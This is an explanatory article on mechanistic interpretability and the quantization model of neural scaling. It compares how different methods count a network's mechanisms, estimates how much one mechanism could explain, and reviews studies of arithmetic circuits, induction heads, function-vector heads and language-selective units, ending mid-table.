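Each subcomponent measures how strongly one pattern, v, is present in the incoming activations and adds a corresponding amount of another pattern, u, to the output. A separate network learns to estimate which subcomponents are needed for each token. Training reduces the number of needed subcomponents while keeping the model's predictions nearly the same when the others are weakened or removed in any combination. There are too many combinations to test them all, so an algorithm searches for the ones that change the predictions most.

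This condition discourages splitting one mechanism into many. Suppose the method replaced a mechanism with 100 narrow copies, each for a different context. In any one context, 99 copies would count as unneeded, so leaving them on should make no difference. But together they would add far too much to the output and spoil the prediction.

The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used about 10,000, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each token. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the available room from half the original amount to four times as much, the number in use hardly changed. This is an advance over dictionaries, because the researcher's choice of size no longer determines the count. Other choices still affect it. When comparing sizes, the researchers counted only subcomponents that were active at least once in a million tokens, and found between 6,500 and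 7,000 in use instead of 10,000.

The decomposition also loses much of what the model has learned. The table shows the loss after various changes and how much of the original training would have reached the same loss.

| What remains | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
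| Only the needed subcomponents | 2.94 | 12% |

An increase in loss of 0.23 corresponds to nearly nine tenths of the original training run. Long searches for harmful combinations also found some that completely ruined the model's predictions, so many of the "unneeded" subcomponents matter in some way. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a good decomposition doesn't have to withstand every such attack.

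Even a perfect decomposition of this kind wouldn't give the number of mechanisms, because each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix and most mechanisms involve several matrices. For example, many language models attend especially to the previous token. In this model, two subcomponents in different matrices together produced much of that behaviour across several attention heads. Any mechanism that used all six dimensions of a curve like the one in Haiku would need at least six subcomponents in a matrix. But some subcomponents seemed to serve two unrelated purposes. The researchers developed a way to combine subcomponents into larger units but rarely used it, so the figure of 10,000 counts subcomponents rather than mechanisms.

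The average of 205 parts per token is still informative. If quanta resemble these parts at all, the typical prediction is highly polygenic.

### Units from the course of learning

Minniti and colleagues looked for quanta in the training history of a three-layer network, which they trained on 300 numbers to turn numerals into words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They estimated how much the changes in each layer improved each of the network's word predictions at each stage of training. They then grouped predictions that improved at the same times and treated each group as evidence of one candidate quantum.

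They stopped adding groups to a layer when the next group would have explained less than 3% of the layer's variation, which left 13 candidate quanta. A finer analysis gave 22. In another experiment, they wrote a program for the same task by hand and divided it into 20 quanta. So even for a task that people can describe completely, the number of units depends on how finely they divide it.

To test the 13 candidates, Minniti and colleagues built a simplified network around them, with about 36% as many parameters as the original. When both networks were given the correct preceding words, they chose the same next word 84.7% of the time. That is impressive for such a compact network, but disagreements accumulate over a full answer. The answer for 346, for example, takes five predictions, including the one that ends it. If disagreements were independent, the two networks would agree on all five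 only about 44% of the time.

Most of the simplified network's working parts had short descriptions that predicted when they would be active, which suggests the candidates aren't arbitrary. But the researchers haven't yet checked whether another training run would produce the same candidates, or whether changing one of them in the simplified network predicts the effect of a similar change in the original. Without those checks, the 13 candidates could be a convenient summary of the network's behaviour rather than mechanisms inside it.

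### Skills that share neurons

The quantization model assumes that each quantum takes up its own share of a network's parameters. If so, we should be able to cut out one skill and leave the others intact. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark tried this with small networks trained on six basic parity problems and two composite ones. Each composite combined three of the basic problems, and the two composites had no bits in common.

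The researchers removed the neurons that mattered least for the first composite, taking out as many as they could while brief retraining still restored the network's performance on it. They hoped the network would lose its ability to solve the second composite, but brief retraining could often partly restore that too. The retraining was too short for a network to learn such a problem from scratch, so part of the mechanism for the second composite must have survived among the neurons that the first one needed. The problems themselves did not require this overlap. Its extent varied greatly with the random seed, and some networks did lose the ability to solve the second composite.

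Training can also reduce the overlap. The researchers trained a network further on the first composite, with a penalty that pushed all the connections of less useful neurons towards zero. They could then remove more neurons and reliably eliminate the second composite. Whether a skill has its own part of the network therefore depends partly on how the network was trained.

### What counts as one mechanism?

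These methods give different counts partly because they look for different things. Minniti and colleagues group predictions that improve at the same time. Bushnaq and colleagues look for parts that can be removed without affecting a prediction. Gradient clustering groups predictions that seem to use the same parameters. Each method reflects a different criterion for treating several parts of a computation as one mechanism:

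- **Learned together:** the network acquires them at the same time.
- **Removable together:** one can remove them as a group without damaging anything else.
- **Reused together:** the network uses them on the same inputs, in whatever contexts those occur.

The parity networks show how these standards can give different answers. In the earlier experiment with four basic problems, the networks learned the basic problems before the composite, so a composite and its parts are separate mechanisms by the standard of learning. They are one mechanism by the standard of reuse, since the network probably computes the three basic parities every time it solves the composite. The two composites are separate by the standard of reuse, because no example requires both. But in a network where their neurons overlap, they are a single mechanism by the standard of removal, because nobody can cleanly remove one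 and keep the other.

In a language model, the same ability could therefore have one mechanism by one criterion and hundreds by another. The quantization model assumes that the criteria coincide, so that a network learns each quantum at a particular point, stores it in dedicated parameters and uses it on a definite set of predictions. When the criteria don't coincide, how often a mechanism is used depends on how mechanisms are counted. If counting characters is one mechanism, the model uses it at every position in a line, but if each of the ten features is a mechanism, the average one is active at only about a fifth of positions.

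The best criterion depends on the purpose. Forecasting when an ability will appear requires knowing which parts a network learns together. Deleting dangerous knowledge requires finding parts that can be removed together, and predicting whether training on one kind of problem will help with another requires knowing which parts the network reuses. A claim that arithmetic has no single mechanism could therefore be true under one criterion and false under another.

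## How much of a broad capability could one mechanism explain?

The quantization model assumes that these criteria agree, so each quantum is one mechanism by any of them. If so, we can calculate how much of a capability one mechanism could explain. The answer ranges from less than 0.1% to more than 90%, depending on which quanta the capability uses. It also depends on what we mean by "explain".

### The most-used quantum

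The broadest capability of a language model is predicting text, which draws on the whole Q Sequence. Of all the occasions on which a network uses any of a capability's quanta, the fraction that belongs to one quantum is that quantum's share of use. If each prediction depends on a single quantum, the share of use for text prediction is the same as the use frequency. By the formula that Michaud and colleagues give for use frequencies, the share of the top quantum is

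p_1 = 1 / ζ(1+α)

where ζ(1+α) is the sum of k^(−(1+α)) over every rank k. Michaud and colleagues didn't calculate this share, so the figures below are new arithmetic based on their formula, not published results.

With Pythia's α of 0.083, the sum is about 12.6, so the most used quantum accounts for about 8% of all uses. With the α of 0.34 originally published for Chinchilla, the sum is about 3.5 and the share is 28%. The table also includes the two values of α that Xu and colleagues obtained with the formula based on the quantization model. The "floor" is the irreducible loss in each fit. The last two columns show how many quanta, starting with the most used, a network must learn to remove 50% and 90% of the reducible loss, if every use of every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount.

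| Fit | Floor | α | Top quantum's share | Quanta for half | Quanta for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0 | 0.083 | 8% | 2,400 | 600 billion |
| Xu, own runs | 0.23 | 0.14 | 13% | 80 | 8 million |
| Chinchilla | 1.7 | 0.34 | 28% | 4 | 500 |
| Xu, other group's runs | 2.32 | 0.50 | 38% | 2 | 60 |

The corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 gives nearly the same results as 0.34. With it, the largest quantum accounts for 29% of the reducible loss, the top four for half, and the top 420 or so for 90%.

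The top quantum has more than half of all uses only if ζ(1+α) is less than 2, which requires an α above about 0.73. All of these fits give values well below that. The corrected Chinchilla exponent for data, 0.37, would imply an α of 0.59 if the model's relation between the exponents held, and the top quantum's share would then be 43%. So if the formula holds for the whole list, no single mechanism explains most of text prediction.

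These are shares of everything an ideal network could learn. A real network has learned only some of the quanta, so the top quantum accounts for a larger share of what it does. At Pythia's α, the top quantum's share would be 17% in a network with 1,000 quanta and 11% in one with a million. A mechanism that is prominent in a small network should therefore be less prominent in a large one, even if the large network uses it just as often.

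### How far to trust these figures

The fits give such different exponents mainly because they use different floors. Pythia's α describes the total loss, as if the floor were zero, while Chinchilla's describes only the part above an estimated floor, and that part falls proportionally faster. If about a quarter of the loss were reducible, an α of 0.34 would appear as a slope of 0.085 in the total, almost exactly the Pythia figure. The two fits by Xu and colleagues follow the same pattern. With a lower floor, the same measured decline is a smaller fraction of the reducible loss, so α comes out smaller.

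The formula covers only the reducible loss, so the Chinchilla figures are a better guide than Pythia's, but both have odd consequences. With Pythia's α, removing 90% of the reducible loss would take about a hundred times as many quanta as there are parameters in the largest model Michaud and colleagues tested. With Chinchilla's α, it would take only 500 quanta, which seems very few for all the grammar, facts and procedures that help predict text.

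A more serious problem is that we can learn little about the top of the list from a loss curve. The slope at any point depends on the quanta that networks of that size are just learning. All the networks in these studies had presumably learned the most common quanta already, so applying the power law to rank 1 is an extrapolation. Suppose use frequencies were proportional to (k+10)^(−(1+α)) instead of k^(−(1+α)). Far down the list, the added 10 makes almost no difference, so the scaling exponent is the same. But with an α of 0.34, the top quantum's share falls from 28% to 3%. A single very common quantum at the top could also account for more than half of all uses without changing the exponent. To find out, researchers would have to measure how often networks use their most common mechanisms.

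### Narrower capabilities

Most capabilities people care about use only some of the quanta. Suppose a specialized capability uses every quantum from rank m onward and none of the more common ones. The largest share any one quantum could have is then roughly α/m. If m is 100, that share is 0.08% at Pythia's α and 0.34% at Chinchilla's, so no mechanism would be even slightly dominant.

Suppose a capability relies on only the quanta at ranks 10, 100 and 1,000. At Pythia's α, each is used about a twelfth as often as the one before, so the quantum at rank 10 accounts for 92% of the uses. At Chinchilla's α, it accounts for 95%. Someone who understood that one mechanism would understand nearly all of what the network does when it uses the capability.

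The shares differ between these cases because the ranks are spaced differently. If a capability uses every hundredth quantum (ranks 100, 200, 300 and so on), the shares are the same as for the whole Q Sequence, because multiplying every rank by 100 lowers every use frequency by the same factor. The top quantum then has 8% or 28% of the uses, although it is no more common than the one with 0.08% or 0.34% in the earlier example. If each rank is at least double the one before, the first quantum has more than half of the uses for any list length and any value of α.

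Under the quantization model, a single mechanism is likely to explain most of a capability that uses one common quantum and a few much rarer ones. Continuing a numbered list might be such a capability, with one general rule and some rare exceptions, such as lists that skip the number 13. A dominant mechanism is unlikely when a capability uses many quanta of similar frequency. Knowledge of history is probably like this, since it includes a great many facts of similar rarity.

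A sudden improvement on a test can come from several closely spaced quanta as well as from one. Eleven quanta at ranks 1,000 to 1,010 would arrive at almost the same network size, so scores would jump, but each would account for only about 9% of the group's uses. A jump is therefore not good evidence that one mechanism is responsible.

### Three meanings of "explain"

So far, we have said that a mechanism explains a capability to the extent that the network uses it. "Explains" can also mean that learning the mechanism removed much of the loss, or that removing the mechanism would do a lot of damage. In the simplest version of the quantization model, where each prediction depends on one quantum and every use brings the same gain, all three measures give the same percentage. Under more realistic assumptions, they can differ greatly.

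When predictions depend on several quanta, a mechanism can take part in nearly every case and still have a small share of all uses. If the average prediction uses ten quanta, a quantum with 8% of all uses helps with 80% of predictions. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart, the average token required 205 subcomponents, so a subcomponent required for every token would have only about 0.5% of all uses. For polygenic predictions, the fraction of cases that involve a mechanism is therefore more informative than its share of uses.

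A common quantum may reduce the loss only a little per use, because a network without it can already predict fairly well. Michaud and colleagues worked out a case of unequal gains in which a network without the relevant quantum predicts from token frequencies alone. In that case, the most common quantum has 8% of the uses at Pythia's α but removes only 1.3% of the reducible loss. At Chinchilla's α, it has 28% of the uses and removes 8% of the reducible loss. Rare quanta matter more when measured by loss removed than by uses, because without them the network would assign very low probability to the tokens they predict.

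How much loss a quantum removes can also depend on what else the network has learned. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 tasks. The answer to each task was the NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) of a parity private to that task and a parity that the tasks shared. On one task they tracked, the loss dropped to a plateau when the network learned the private parity and dropped again when it learned the shared one.

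The task determines the height of the plateau. A network that uses neither input and always predicts 1 with probability 3/4 has a loss of 0.81 bits. A single input determines the answer when it is 0 but leaves both answers equally likely when it is 1, so a network that uses only one input has an average loss of 0.5 bits. With both inputs, the loss is zero. Whichever part the network learns first therefore removes 38% of the loss, and the second removes the other 62%, although both parts contribute to the answer in exactly the same way.

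Consider a word problem in which someone has 12 apples and gives 5 away. A network has to recognize that the problem calls for subtraction, and then subtract. If you remove the mechanism for either step, the network will get nearly every such problem wrong, so each removal destroys about 100% of the ability. The damage from the two removals adds up to about 200%, so these percentages can't be shares of a whole.

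The table compares four ways two equally important parts might produce an answer. The percentages are fractions of the loss that the two parts remove together. They are based on the assumption that after one part is removed, the network predicts as well as it can with the other.

| How the parts work together | Removed by the part learned first | Removed by the part learned second | Damage from removing either | Sum of damages |
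|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each handles half of the cases | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| NAND | 38% | 62% | 62% | 123% |
| Parity (both needed) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 200% |
| Either is enough | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The measures agree only in the top row, which is the case the share-of-use calculation assumes. Liu and colleagues, who studied when models learn 91 short tasks, note that the Quantization Hypothesis typically treats skills as independent contributions that add up. When skills form a chain, a mechanism can be essential to a capability without being specific to it or even an interesting part of it. A network that couldn't tell digits from letters would fail every arithmetic test, but we wouldn't conclude that recognizing digits is most of arithmetic skill. In the bottom row, removing one part has no effect because the other takes over, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the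 part does nothing.

A claim that one mechanism explains 80% of a capability is therefore incomplete until we know what the 80% measures. A large drop in performance when the mechanism is removed would be weak evidence that it makes up most of the capability. The evidence would be stronger if the network also used the mechanism in most cases and did well on those cases using little else.

### Widely used mechanisms that appear late

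The calculation also assumes that a network learns the most widely used quanta first. Michaud has suggested that some mechanisms may be widely used but hard to learn, and so appear late. A capability might then depend for a long time on many narrow quanta, such as memorized sums, until the network learned a general method that handled most cases. Someone who studied a small network would conclude that the capability had no main mechanism, which would be wrong for a larger network.

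Minniti and colleagues propose that a quantum's priority is its use frequency divided by its difficulty, which gives a rough idea of how late such a mechanism could appear. If a quantum were used as often as the top one but were a million times harder to learn, a network would learn it at about the same time as a quantum of ordinary difficulty used a millionth as often. The ordinary quantum is near rank 350,000 at Pythia's α and near rank 30,000 at Chinchilla's.

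*Olmo Hybrid* restates the quantization model to allow for such cases. Each task k requires its own amount of data, T_k, and its own number of parameters. A network can learn the task once the dataset contains at least T_k/p_k tokens, where p_k is the fraction of tokens the task helps with. For example, a skill that helps with 1% of tokens but takes a billion uses to learn requires 100 billion tokens. So does a fact that helps with one token in ten million and takes 10,000 uses to learn. Among tasks with enough data, the most frequent are allocated parameters first, so the hard skill would displace many rare facts in a network with limited room. In this version of the theory, if there is too little data to learn a widely used mechanism, adding parameters can't help, but adding data might, even in a fairly small network.

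Some experiments show that a widely used mechanism isn't always learned first. In the 32-task experiment by Minniti and colleagues, the network learned the parity shared by the tasks only after it had learned the private parity of the task the researchers tracked. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on artificial data in which every level of difficulty was equally common. The network learned the easiest items first and the hardest last.

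If a language model suddenly learned a very widely used mechanism late in training, its loss should drop visibly. At Pythia's α, learning the imaginary quantum above at rank 350,000 would remove about a fifth of the remaining reducible loss in one step. At Chinchilla's α and rank 30,000, it would remove more than nine-tenths. Visible drops do occur. Minniti and colleagues mention earlier work in which a kind of attention that follows the grammar of a sentence appeared during a brief drop in loss. But such drops don't regularly appear in the later parts of loss curves.

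Wang and colleagues provide a more sensitive check. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of text and recorded its loss on individual tokens at many points during training. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took the curve's midpoint as the time the model learned that token. If the model had suddenly acquired a mechanism that mattered for several percent of tokens, many tokens would have had nearly the same learning time. Instead, the learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later.

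This is evidence against a very widely used mechanism that arrived suddenly late in that training run. But the method records only the main drop for each token, so it could miss a mechanism that helped slightly with many tokens, and it would miss one that the model learned gradually. A mechanism could also explain most of a narrow capability while being rarely used in text as a whole. If long addition accounts for one token in 100,000, a general method for it could arrive late and handle nearly all of it without visibly changing the overall loss or the learning times.

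### The comparison with human height

Michaud and colleagues borrowed the word "polygenic" from genetics, where height is a well-studied example of a trait without a main cause. According to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*, twin studies attribute about 80% of the variation in height to inherited differences, but the 180 genetic variants that researchers had linked to height by 2010 explained only about 10%.

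*A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) combined data on 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants associated with height, each a difference in a single letter of DNA. Together, these account for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, or an average of 0.003% each. Smaller studies had tended to find the variants with larger effects, and later ones added many with smaller effects. Increasing the number of participants of European ancestry from 2.5 million to 4 million raised the number of variants found from 7,020 to 9,863, but raised the share of variation they could predict by less than 2.7 percentage points.

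As in the Q Sequence, many small contributions to height, discovered roughly from largest to smallest, can jointly explain much of the trait even though none explains a noticeable part alone. But we can't infer how many processes are at work from the list of variants alone. The variants lie in 7,209 segments that cover about 21% of the genome, and they cluster near genes already known to affect skeletal growth. Yengo and colleagues found that data on about 250,000 people was enough to identify the broad biological processes involved. Thousands of quanta might similarly work through a much smaller number of shared steps.

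In genetics, too, the causes of ordinary variation in a trait can differ from the causes of its severe failures. The densest cluster of common variants that affect height, with 25 variants, is near a gene called *ACAN*. Each changes height very little, but some mutations in the gene itself cause syndromes with short stature. *Common Variants Show Predicted Polygenic Effects on Height* compared 1,214 people from about the tallest and shortest 1.5% of two large groups. The tall people's common variants were about what their height would suggest, but those of the shortest people were less extreme than expected, so something else must have contributed to their short stature.

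The analogy fails in several ways. Yengo's 40% refers to differences between people. A gene that works the same way in everyone explains none of those differences, even if nobody could grow without it. A quantum's share of use concerns a single network's predictions, so it can be large even if every network has learned that quantum. The percentage for height also depends on the population. The same variants explain only about 10–20% of the variation in populations of other ancestries, probably because the variants' frequencies and their correlations with nearby DNA that affects growth are different there. A quantum's share of use would also change with the mix of questions on a test, but simply because the network would need it more or less often.

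Geneticists can predict height fairly well by adding up the separate effects of genetic variants. Adding effects works much less well for a calculation in which every step is needed. Variants also have known positions in the DNA, so researchers can list them before knowing what any of them does, but there is no agreed list of quanta.

The most important difference is that people inherit many different combinations of variants, while networks, if the quantization model is right, usually learn quanta in the same order. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of one genetic variant while the others vary. But a network that has learned the 1,000th quantum would usually have learned the 999 before it, so comparing large networks with small ones would show what a whole stretch of the Q Sequence contributes, but not what any single quantum does. To isolate the effect of one quantum, researchers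 have to intervene inside a network.

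## How much do the best-studied mechanisms explain?

Researchers intervene inside networks in two main ways. In ablation, they set the outputs of some of a network's parts to zero or to an average and see how much worse the network does. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, such as 226 − 68 and 21 + 17, and copy one part's output from one run into the other. If the answer changes, the part must carry information the network uses. These methods have produced detailed accounts of how networks do simple arithmetic, learn from a prompt and process language.

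### Arithmetic as many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters add, subtract, multiply and divide. Each problem had two numbers, each small enough to be a single token. Most of the results below are for Llama 3 8B.

Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the problem, where the later MLP layers, which process each token separately, work out the answer. These parts form a circuit, a subset of the network that carries out a task. When the researchers replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with averages, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave to the correct answer. But most of the model's MLP layers take part in the computation, which makes this result less impressive than it sounds.

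Nikankin and colleagues then looked at single neurons in the later layers. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for good performance, for a total of 3,200 for each operation. Many of them follow a simple rule. For example, one neuron is active in subtraction problems when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Each neuron raises the correct answer's score only slightly, but together they raise it enough for the model to choose that answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

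The researchers matched 91% of the neurons to at least one type of rule, though a match required only about 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron and the problems its rule covered. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. No type was essential, because other rules also applied to each problem. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation.

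So far, arithmetic looks like a capability with no main mechanism, but not much like a set of discrete quanta. Problems that the model got wrong had more applicable neurons, on average, than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. The strength of the rules seems to matter more than whether the model has them. In Pythia, the final set of neurons also took shape gradually during training, but the researchers started from the earliest saved version with good arithmetic, so they would have missed an earlier sudden gain.

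### Arithmetic as rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe a more unified method. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nikankin and colleagues had also used the first two models.

In all three models, the activations for a number a lie roughly on a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. On a circle with period T, the number sits at an angle of 360° × a/T. The main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each circle takes up two dimensions and the line takes up one, so nine dimensions describe a number. To add two numbers, a network could add their angles on every circle. This is like moving a clock hand forward, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method the Clock algorithm.

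One test of the helix replaced a number's real activations with the fitted helix version. The replacement had 86% of the effect of the real activations for addition and 95% for subtracting 23, but only about two-thirds for multiplying by 1.5 or for solving x − a = 0. The helix is therefore close to a complete description of what the network uses for addition and subtraction, but it leaves out more of what other operations need.

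The two researchers also traced which parts of GPT-J move and change the helices. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching them all, and patching 11 of the 28 MLP layers had 95%. The model still completed 80% of the problems with only 1% of its neurons intact. When the inputs to these neurons were replaced with predictions from a formula built from waves with the four periods, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

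The main gap is the addition itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the layers that take in the helices for a and b and produce a helix for a + b, but they couldn't isolate the calculation that turns the first two into the third. They suspect that it uses identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

They also acknowledge that rotation may be only one of several methods a network uses at once. The evidence for rotation was weaker in Llama than in the other two models.

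### One sum, three accounts

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, used features from a large dictionary to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, adding about 36 to about 60 to get something near 92. The other finds the last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

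The Clock algorithm would reach the same answer by adding angles. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. They add up to 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. The straight line distinguishes 95 from 195. In principle, the line and the circle with period 100 are enough, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that circle, so a small error would give 94 or 96. The circle with period 10 reduces this risk because neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on it.

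In a bag of heuristics, no part of the network would compute the whole sum. Suppose one neuron boosts answers from 90 to 110, another boosts odd answers and a third boosts multiples of 5. Only 95 and 105 get all three boosts, and a fourth neuron that boosts answers below 100 would put 95 ahead.

These accounts mostly describe the same thing at different levels. A number's position on the circle with period 2 determines whether it is odd, and its position on the circle with period 5 determines whether it is a multiple of 5. An arc of the circle with period 100, together with the line, can pick out a range such as 90 to 110. A neuron that follows one of Nikankin's rules could therefore be responding to a number's position on Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix. Haiku's last-digit path resembles the circle with period 10, although Lindsey and colleagues studied a different model with a different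 method.

They differ on how a network gets from the two numbers to their sum. If it uses a rotation, the same operation handles every pair of numbers. If it uses a lookup table, as Lindsey and colleagues believe, it has memorized the last digit of the sum separately for each of 55 pairs of digits, such as 5 for 6 and 9. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 would then help with only 2% of randomly chosen two-digit sums, while a rotation mechanism would help with all of them. The largest mechanism's share of use for addition could therefore be tiny or close to 100%, depending on the one step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. The lookup features might also be fragments of a rotation, just as the ten features for counting characters were fragments of a curve.

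A narrow mechanism can still be useful in many contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 and 9 active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in an academic citation, where the model had to infer a journal's publication year from its volume number. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. They traced individual examples like these and didn't measure how much of Haiku's arithmetic the two paths explain.

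When a model adds two small numbers, a small fraction of its neurons does most of the computation, and much of that computation uses a common representation of numbers. Nobody has shown that a common operation performs most of it. Arithmetic also includes much more than these sums. A model that splits long numbers into several tokens needs extra steps to put them together, and a model solving a word problem has to recognize what to add. Lindsey and colleagues left open how Haiku recognizes that a citation calls for addition.

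### Induction heads and in-context learning

Language models can improve at a task while reading a prompt, without any change to their parameters. This ability, called in-context learning, is probably the best candidate for a broad capability with one dominant mechanism. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads produce most of it.

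An induction head relies on an attention head in an earlier layer to continue repeated text. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the current word is "Mrs". The earlier head has marked each word with the identity of the word before it, so "Dursley" carries the information that it followed "Mrs". The induction head can then find "Dursley" and raise the probability that it comes next.

The procedure works for any repeated sequence, including random tokens, because it doesn't depend on what the words are. But it can make predictions worse. When "Mrs Potter" first appears in the story, a network predicts the name less accurately after forming induction heads than it did before.

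Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. They studied 34 networks, and in those with more than one layer, this drop grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training. A drop of 0.4 means that the network gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed at the same time, and the overall loss curve had a bump, as one would expect from a very widely used mechanism.

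One-layer networks have no earlier layer to mark words in this way, and they showed little in-context learning. When the researchers changed the design so that a single layer could form an induction head, these networks improved too. In small attention-only networks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

The evidence was weaker for larger networks because Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and relied mainly on the timing. They noted that networks might have learned something more general at that moment, such as how to combine layers, that made both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. They also had to assume that induction heads in large models can match similar words as well as identical ones, since copying alone couldn't explain translation or other abstract tasks.

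### Function-vector heads

In-context learning also commonly means the ability to perform a task after seeing a few examples of it. If a prompt lists "hot, cold" and "tall, short" and then gives "big", the model should continue with "small". Simple copying can't produce this answer, because "small" isn't in the prompt.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. To find the function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and patched in the recorded output of one head at a time. They counted a head as a function-vector head if its recorded output made the correct answer more likely.

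They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But heads that scored highly on one measure also tended to score fairly highly on the other. Removing the top induction heads could therefore do damage because some of them also worked as function-vector heads. To separate the two effects, they removed heads of one kind while keeping the top 2% of the other kind.

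| Meaning of in-context learning | Removing induction heads | Removing function-vector heads |
|---|---|---|
| Lower loss later in a text | Larger effect, in models with over 345 million parameters | Smaller effect |
| Correct answers after ten examples | About the same effect as removing random heads, in models with over a billion parameters | Large drop in accuracy |

Olsson's claim is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's because they concern different capabilities with the same name. The two kinds of head were about equally important for learning from examples in the smallest model. As model size increased, function-vector heads became more important and the difference in the first row shrank.

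Other tasks depend more on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial sequences whose structure they had to learn from the prompt. Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion kept only a little of its ability. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

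Function-vector heads are also an example of a broad mechanism that arrives late. In the Pythia models, induction heads formed suddenly after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000 steps and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many of them had started out as induction heads, but no function-vector head turned into an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps a network learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

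The case for a dominant mechanism is stronger here than in arithmetic. Removing the function-vector heads hurts performance a lot, and adding their combined output to a prompt with shuffled answers restored most of the lost accuracy in most of the models. But that output differs for each task, and it only specifies which task the rest of the network should perform. Identifying the task as finding opposites isn't enough to produce "small". Function-vector heads may be a first step shared by thousands of skills that otherwise have little in common.

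Some evidence suggests that such a first step also works for instructions. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that give examples of it. On average, 73% of the heads it linked to a task were the same for both kinds of prompt. But unrelated tasks often used different heads, so even this step may not be a single mechanism.

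### Units that respond to language

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by comparing brain activity when people read sentences with activity when they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same test to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then ranked its units (the individual numbers its layers output) by how much more strongly they responded to the sentences.

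The researchers then removed the top-ranked units from ten models. Removing the top 0.125%, about 160 units in a model like Llama 3 8B, lowered scores on tests of grammar and language understanding by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. When the researchers removed the top 1%, the models responded to "The quick brown fox" with gibberish, but they still completed the sentence when random units were removed instead.

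These results show that the models need the units for language, but not that the units form one mechanism. Sentences differ from strings of non-words in grammar, meaning and familiarity, so units with different functions could all rank highly. The researchers also chose the size of the set, and every model has a top 1% whether or not those units work together. A unit with a small function can still be essential to language, just as recognizing digits is a small but essential part of arithmetic.

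Performance also fell much more on judging whether a sentence is grammatical and recognizing its sentiment than on two tests of inference. One way to look for separate mechanisms would be to remove different parts of the set and see whether each part affects different skills. Evidence of sharing between skills is more informative when the skills are closely related, as in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), which concerns rules such as matching a verb to its subject.

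AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units that specialize in demanding reasoning and units that specialize in understanding other people's beliefs. They found the first kind in only three of ten models and the second in only four. They may have missed some, because they used only one benchmark for each ability and tested no model with more than 13 billion parameters.

### Parts shared across reasoning tasks

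A larger study, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), found more specialization. Han, Andreas and colleagues tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains. For each task, they used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference and selected the top 0.1%. They then replaced the activity of the neurons selected for one task with those neurons' activity on the other problem in the pair, and measured accuracy on every other task.

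| Domain of the neurons | Average drop on other tasks in the domain | Average drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code) | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
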